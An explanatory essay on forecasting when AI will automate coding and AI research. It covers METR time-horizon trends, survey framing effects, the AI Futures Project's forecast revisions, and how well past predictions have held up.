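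Nobody has built a ten-year task. It might consist of thousands of routine steps or of one extremely difficult proof, and an AI could be good at one and hopeless at the other. Kwa raises a similar problem with a three-year horizon, which could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the project entirely alone. METR's older tasks include no conversations with a manager or colleagues, so results on them can't be used to determine which meaning is right.

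The kind of task matters as much as its length. By Greenblatt's estimate, the best models of March 2026 may already have had a 50% horizon longer than Jurkovic's 1.5 months on easy-to-check software. They were still not superhuman coders, because they often made poor decisions when they had no good test to guide them.

### Must the trend bend upward?

Some forecasters expect the doubling of horizons to speed up because an AI that was better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. So if such an AI will ever exist, each doubling must eventually take less time than the one before. Kwa calls this a good argument.

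In Lifland and Jurkovic's version of this trend, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that takes 3.24. Infinitely many doublings would then take 40 months in total. Lifland gave a 45% chance to this kind of growth and Jurkovic gave 40%. Both gave a 10% chance to doublings that take longer each time, and the rest to steady doubling.

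The argument works if the horizon is relative to humans, meaning the longest task on which the AI succeeds at least as often as people do. Suppose humans have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours with a β of 0.5, and an AI has a horizon of three hours with a β of 0.6. The AI is better on short tasks, but its higher β makes its success fall faster as tasks get longer. Both succeed 11% of the time at 96 hours, which is therefore the AI's relative horizon. If the AI's β were 0.52, its relative horizon would be more than 11,000 years. If its β were 0.5, the AI would be better at every length and its relative horizon would be infinite.

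*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for measuring horizons in this relative way. The horizon in its title is about 844,000 years. Results can get this extreme when the human and AI curves are nearly parallel. Its author accepts that the exact horizon depends heavily on the human baseline. The estimated date of human-level performance is less sensitive, moving from early to late 2026 with a stronger baseline. The essay also argues that METR's usual method may understate progress, because it requires the same 50% success rate on long tasks even though people succeed less often on them.

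The main objection to the infinite-horizon argument is that METR's published horizons are absolute. In the example with a β of 0.5, the AI beats humans at every length but still has an absolute horizon of three hours. An infinite horizon on METR's scale would require it to pass at least half of the tasks at every length, which humans can't do either. An AI can therefore become superhuman at a finite point on METR's chart. Steady doubling could take it there, so the infinite-horizon argument gives no reason to expect the trend to depart from steady doubling.

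The horizon might also grow faster and faster because agents get better at repairing their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake per hour and fails the task unless it repairs every one. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, its 50% horizon is about 7 hours. At 95% the horizon is about 14 hours, and at 97.5% it is about 28. Each doubling needs half as much improvement as the one before, so steady progress at repairing mistakes would make each doubling come sooner than the last. The horizon would become infinite only if the agent repaired every mistake, and some long tasks may need an insight that repairing mistakes can't supply.

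Greenblatt thinks this acceleration has already begun on easy-to-check software. METR's broader data are less clear. When METR compared trends for models released from 2019 to March 2025, steady doubling fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, later fitted four reasonable statistical models to a newer version of the data. They fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

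The fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 could be part of a continuing acceleration or a single change to a faster but steady pace. A single change fits METR's figures slightly better so far, because horizons were already doubling about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025 and the November 2026 figure shows no further acceleration. But the new tasks are harder than the old ones, which makes the two periods difficult to compare.

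## How the definition moves the forecast date

In late 2023, AI researchers gave very different dates for two milestones that sound alike. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. The combined forecast of 1,714 of them gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The combined forecast of 774 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116.

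### Every task or every occupation

The first milestone arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both, Grace and colleagues told people to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Both milestones require higher quality as well as lower cost, a stricter standard than cost-adjusted parity, but neither definition specifies which workers the machines must outperform.

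Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. The gap was even bigger in the 2022 version of the survey, which put tasks at 2060 and occupations at 2164. In the first version, a 2016 survey of 352 researchers described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), machines that could do every task were about 45 years away and full automation of labor was 122 years away.

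Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have changed their answers.
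- Some people may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.
- Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

The explanation about physical work fits poorly with the jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners. The explanation about particular jobs seems more plausible, because a single difficult occupation can delay the date when all occupations are automated, and respondents had just been asked to think of one.

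The forecast date also depends on the format of the question. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

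In another inconsistency, respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems. That is three years after the survey's date for machines being better than humans at every task. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have held both views. AI Futures cites the survey's framing effects as a reason not to rely on experts' dates, since most experts don't seem to have thought much about the subject.

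### Three calculations

Wording has less effect on a forecast that follows a steady trend, because we can calculate how much later a stricter requirement will be met:

delay = doubling time × log₂(new requirement / old requirement)

A definition that requires a time horizon ten times longer takes 3.3 more doublings to meet. That delays the forecast date by 12 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or by 23 months at the older doubling time of seven months. The choice of definition therefore moves the date less when AI improves faster.

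**Time horizons.** The best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. The table shows how long it would take to reach longer horizons if the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months. The last column is for an 80% success rate, the rate Lifland and Jurkovic used for their superhuman coder. It relies on an early METR finding, which they cite, that a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. That would put today's 80% horizon at 5.4 hours.

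| Required horizon | Months away at 50% success | Months away at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month (160 hours) | 9 | 18 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 22 | 31 |
| Three work-years | 28 | 36 |
| Ten work-years | 34 | 43 |

AI would complete tasks of one work-month with 50% success around August 2027, and tasks of ten work-years with 80% success around June 2030. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% accounts for about eight months of that difference. Jurkovic's requirement for a superhuman coder was 1.5 work-months and Lifland's was ten work-years, so their dates would be 23 months apart even if they agreed about everything else.

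The kind of work matters about as much. By Greenblatt's estimate, horizons on easy-to-check software are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, which would make every date in the table 16 months earlier. The date for a work-month at 50% success would already have passed. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work suggests horizons 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, which would make the dates 18 months later. Both adjustments assume that horizons on other kinds of work double as quickly as on METR's tasks, which nobody has shown.

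Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI falls 13-fold each year. At that rate, AI would become 30 times cheaper in about 16 months and 900 times cheaper in about 32. The superhuman coder's requirements for speed and number can be read as a factor of 30 or of 900, so the choice of reading moves the date by about 16 months.

The 16-month figure is based on a constant rate of price decline, but in Roodman and Bye's data the quarterly price fall for a new ability slows from 66% to 32% over two years. If it slowed steadily, the first 30-fold saving would take a little under a year and the second a little under two. The stricter reading would then add more time than the simple calculation suggests. If an AI is already ten times cheaper than a person, its price needs to fall only another threefold, which takes about five months at the constant rate. If prices fell only 40% a year, as in Zhu's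 index of the whole market, a 30-fold saving would take more than six years.

**Coding uplift.** *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduces a simple way to forecast the automated coder from coding uplift. The method subtracts 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and a doubling time of five months. On those estimates, the remainder would grow from 1 to 19 in 21 months, giving an uplift of 20 in May 2028, and to 31 in 25 months, giving an uplift of 32 in September 2028.

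The 20 and 32 are two estimates of the uplift at which an automated coder would arrive, and choosing between them changes the date by less than four months. A much weaker milestone, an uplift of 10, would come only five months before the uplift of 20. This is one reason the three forecasters give this method the most weight. By contrast, they aren't sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

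The method is much more sensitive to the starting point. If the uplift in August was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a rough lower bound, an uplift of 20 is 44 months away. If it was 4, the average in Anthropic's staff survey, an uplift of 20 is 13 months away. The doubling time is also uncertain. Taken at face value, the rise from 1.25 to 4 in Anthropic's surveys implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was unusually good for its release date, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to others who thought growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, an uplift of 20 would arrive in 15 months instead of 21.

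### What the cost and speed conditions added

In 2025, forecasters estimated how much time the superhuman coder's cost and speed requirements would add. Their medians, given in Lifland and Jurkovic's document, ranged from 6 months (Jurkovic) to 13.5 months (FutureSearch). If the definition had required only human speed and cost, the forecasts would have been earlier by roughly those amounts.

For each forecaster, this was about a sixth of the sum of the medians for all the steps towards the milestone. The estimates are in months of progress at the 2024 pace, so the calendar delay would be shorter if AI were already speeding up research by then.

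The forecasters were very unsure. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to four years. Jurkovic thought the first AI able to do the work would most likely be 10 to 100 times too expensive, but also that it might be cheap from the start, because developers may never let running costs rise far above human wages. In that case, the requirement for speed and cost would hardly delay the milestone.

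The AI Futures model from December 2025 gives dates for both the automated coder and the superhuman coder. With Lifland's settings, the automated coder arrives in late 2030 and the superhuman coder in December 2031. The first date is the median of many simulated futures and the second comes from a single run with median settings, so the gap of about a year is approximate. That gap is surprisingly small given that a superhuman coder does at least 900 times as much work on the same share of a company's computing. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a 900-fold saving would take 32 months. The model's gap can be shorter because its automated coder speeds up the research that leads to the superhuman coder.

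### When the model changes instead

The same December update moved the forecast date for the superhuman coder several years later, but in this case the definition had almost no effect. With median settings, the older *AI 2027* model that extended the trend in time horizons gave January 2027, or September 2028 if horizons kept doubling at a steady rate. The new model gives December 2031, which is 3.25 to 5 years later.

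AI Futures breaks down the five-year difference as follows:

- **About two years** came from expecting less help from AI before the milestone. The old model had left out part of the effect of diminishing returns, by which each further improvement in software takes more research than the last. It also overestimated how much early AI systems would speed up research, partly because of a bug.
- **About one year** came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
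- **About one year** came from including the computing power needed for experiments, which the old model had ignored.
- **About one year** came from new estimates of other quantities, mostly to do with time horizons. About 0.6 years of this was because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

Only about 0.6 of the five years clearly came from new evidence about AI, so the change in the forecast from 2027 to 2031 does not show that AI progress had stalled.

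A single modelling assumption can have an even larger effect. If horizons doubled at a steady rate instead of faster and faster, Kokotajlo's December forecast for the automated coder would be five years later, in 2034. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reports that changing this assumption in the same model could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, without any change in the definition. The infinite-horizon argument is the theoretical case for faster and faster doubling, so a dispute about how to interpret METR's chart can move the forecast more than the choice of milestone does.

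### The forecasts since 2025

The headline milestone has changed twice since *AI 2027*, so the successive dates don't all refer to the same event. The table shows the published medians of two of the forecasters. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must qualify as an automated coder and also have the research taste of the best human researcher.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
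| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The first row gives the date from Lifland's overall judgement, which was later than the date from either model in the document. For the same milestone, Jurkovic's date was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. Lifland's date in the second row is about two years later than in the first, even though the milestone is easier. The delay would have been longer if the milestone had stayed the same.

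In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. It said the reasons included METR's new set of tasks, strong results from recent models, and a shorter estimated doubling time for horizons. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one.

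Cutting the requirement had the same effect as weakening the definition, though the official definition didn't change. With a doubling time of four months, cutting the requirement to a third moves the forecast date a little over six months earlier. Kokotajlo's date moved by about a year and a half, so this may account for roughly a third of the change. The rest came from evidence that AI was improving faster than expected.

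In August, the forecasts became only slightly earlier, but they had more support. The forecasters estimated the automated coder's arrival in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

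The August update also made all the forecasts conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Before that, some of the forecasters had been predicting when a milestone would actually arrive. If governments or companies do slow AI down, a milestone could arrive years after the forecast date without proving the forecast wrong.

### The November revision

By November, the forecasts had moved again, by much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a SAR in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main reason is that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of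 an AI speedup that large by November.

This time the forecast date moved earlier even though the definition became stricter. A SAR has to do everything an automated coder does and more, but Kokotajlo's new date for the SAR is earlier than the April date for the automated coder. If a SAR arrives in 2027, an automated coder must arrive by then too. The stricter definition can't explain the earlier date, so the shift comes from new evidence and how the forecasters interpreted it.

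They tried several methods, all for the same milestone:

- **Their full model**, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027.
- **Extending the recent trend in research taste** leads to July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty about the inputs.
- **Extending Anthropic's figures** for how much of its research AI has automated leads to late 2027.
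- **Extending the productivity gains that staff report** leads to mid-2028.

The choice of method therefore moves the date by well over a year. The full model gives the earliest date, partly because it accounts for automation speeding up research further. It also usually assumes that AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which is hard to check.

Much of the evidence behind the revision is private. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) relays that the forecasters have a public chart to support their finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but much less public evidence that AI accounts for 80% of that speedup, and therefore that AI's effect is a factor of about 1.7. If AI accounted for only half of the speedup, the factor would be 1.45.

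The dates also depend on the range of work the milestone covers. Lifland and colleagues give only a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The same evidence can also shift forecasts for different milestones by different amounts. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Recent gains show that extra AI labour can speed up research, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later.

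### Two other forecasts

Kwa's model for METR, from February 2026, is a useful check because it has 8 adjustable parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It treats coding and research taste as one kind of work and forecasts the fraction f of AI research that AI can do. Humans do the rest, and their work limits the overall speed, so research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. That is 20 times at 95% automation and 100 times at 99%.

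The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Lower thresholds would be reached earlier, and the gap can be estimated from the forecast's inputs. With a middle value for how easily AI progress turns into automation, going from 95% to 99% requires about 110 times as much effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. At the growth rates Kwa assumes for early 2026, this would take a little under two years, or less if automation sped up progress.

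The model gives no date for 100% automation because Kwa assumed that AI would approach full automation without ever reaching it. The AI Futures model does give a date, because it assumes that AI eventually becomes capable enough to do all coding. Kwa's 2032 date is for 99% automation, so citing it as a date for full automation would misreport the forecast. Kwa made these assumptions to be conservative, and still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down.

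Whether Greenblatt or Lifland is more optimistic about AI progress depends on the milestone. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, Greenblatt first gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research, with a 25% chance by mid-2028. After more thought, Greenblatt moved to slightly later dates and reported being close to Lifland overall. Compared with Lifland, however, Greenblatt expected an automated coder sooner and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything later.

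Forecasters who use the same definition can still give very different dates. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April medians for the automated coder were two years apart, more than the one-year gap between the automated coder and the superhuman coder in their December model. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader pointed out that their dates for more general AI hadn't been converging either, and the forecasters agreed that this was worrying.

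### Can past forecasts be scored?

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for the superhuman coder, because the milestone hasn't arrived and most of the dates are still in the future. For now, we have to score predictions about intermediate steps. Some much older AI forecasts have already failed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

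Most of these forecasts were too slow. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. Todd's own predictions were also too slow. One was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

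Cotra also revised a forecast early in 2026, after Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, and wrote of having underestimated AI "again". But some errors were overestimates. Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about half a year later.

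A forecast's score also depends on definitions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, after first averaging predictions within categories. Averaging the individual predictions directly gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%. By August, with newer data and some predictions removed, the group's estimate was 70% to 90%.

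Kokotajlo uses these percentages to adjust the forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. One of the scores was for public attention to AI, which has little to do with how quickly AI improves. Kokotajlo suggested in the comments that they should perhaps have left it out, which would have made the estimated arrival earlier.

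Todd's FrontierMath prediction was easy to score because everyone could see the result. But accurate benchmark predictions don't guarantee an accurate date for the final milestone, the automated coder. Its last requirement, such as working without clear feedback, could turn out to be much harder than the rest.

### No date for abilities no human has

There are no comparable forecasts for when AI will gain an ability that no human has. All three calculations measure AI against a known amount of human work. Extending the trends can show when AI might pass that amount, but not when it will pass what people could achieve with far more time and money.

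If "superhuman" means doing what a huge team of experts can't, then forecasting when AI will reach that level requires knowing what such a team could do, as well as how AI will progress. Even if we knew that an AI would prove a certain theorem in March 2028, we would still have to know whether the team could prove it too.

Forecasters can instead predict when AI will reach a substitute milestone, such as solving a problem that people have failed to solve for a long time. The researchers in the 2023 survey predicted that AI would solve problems like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2050. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about 24 years earlier than predicted, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A human mathematician guided the Riemann proof, so whether it counts depends on how much help the forecast allowed.
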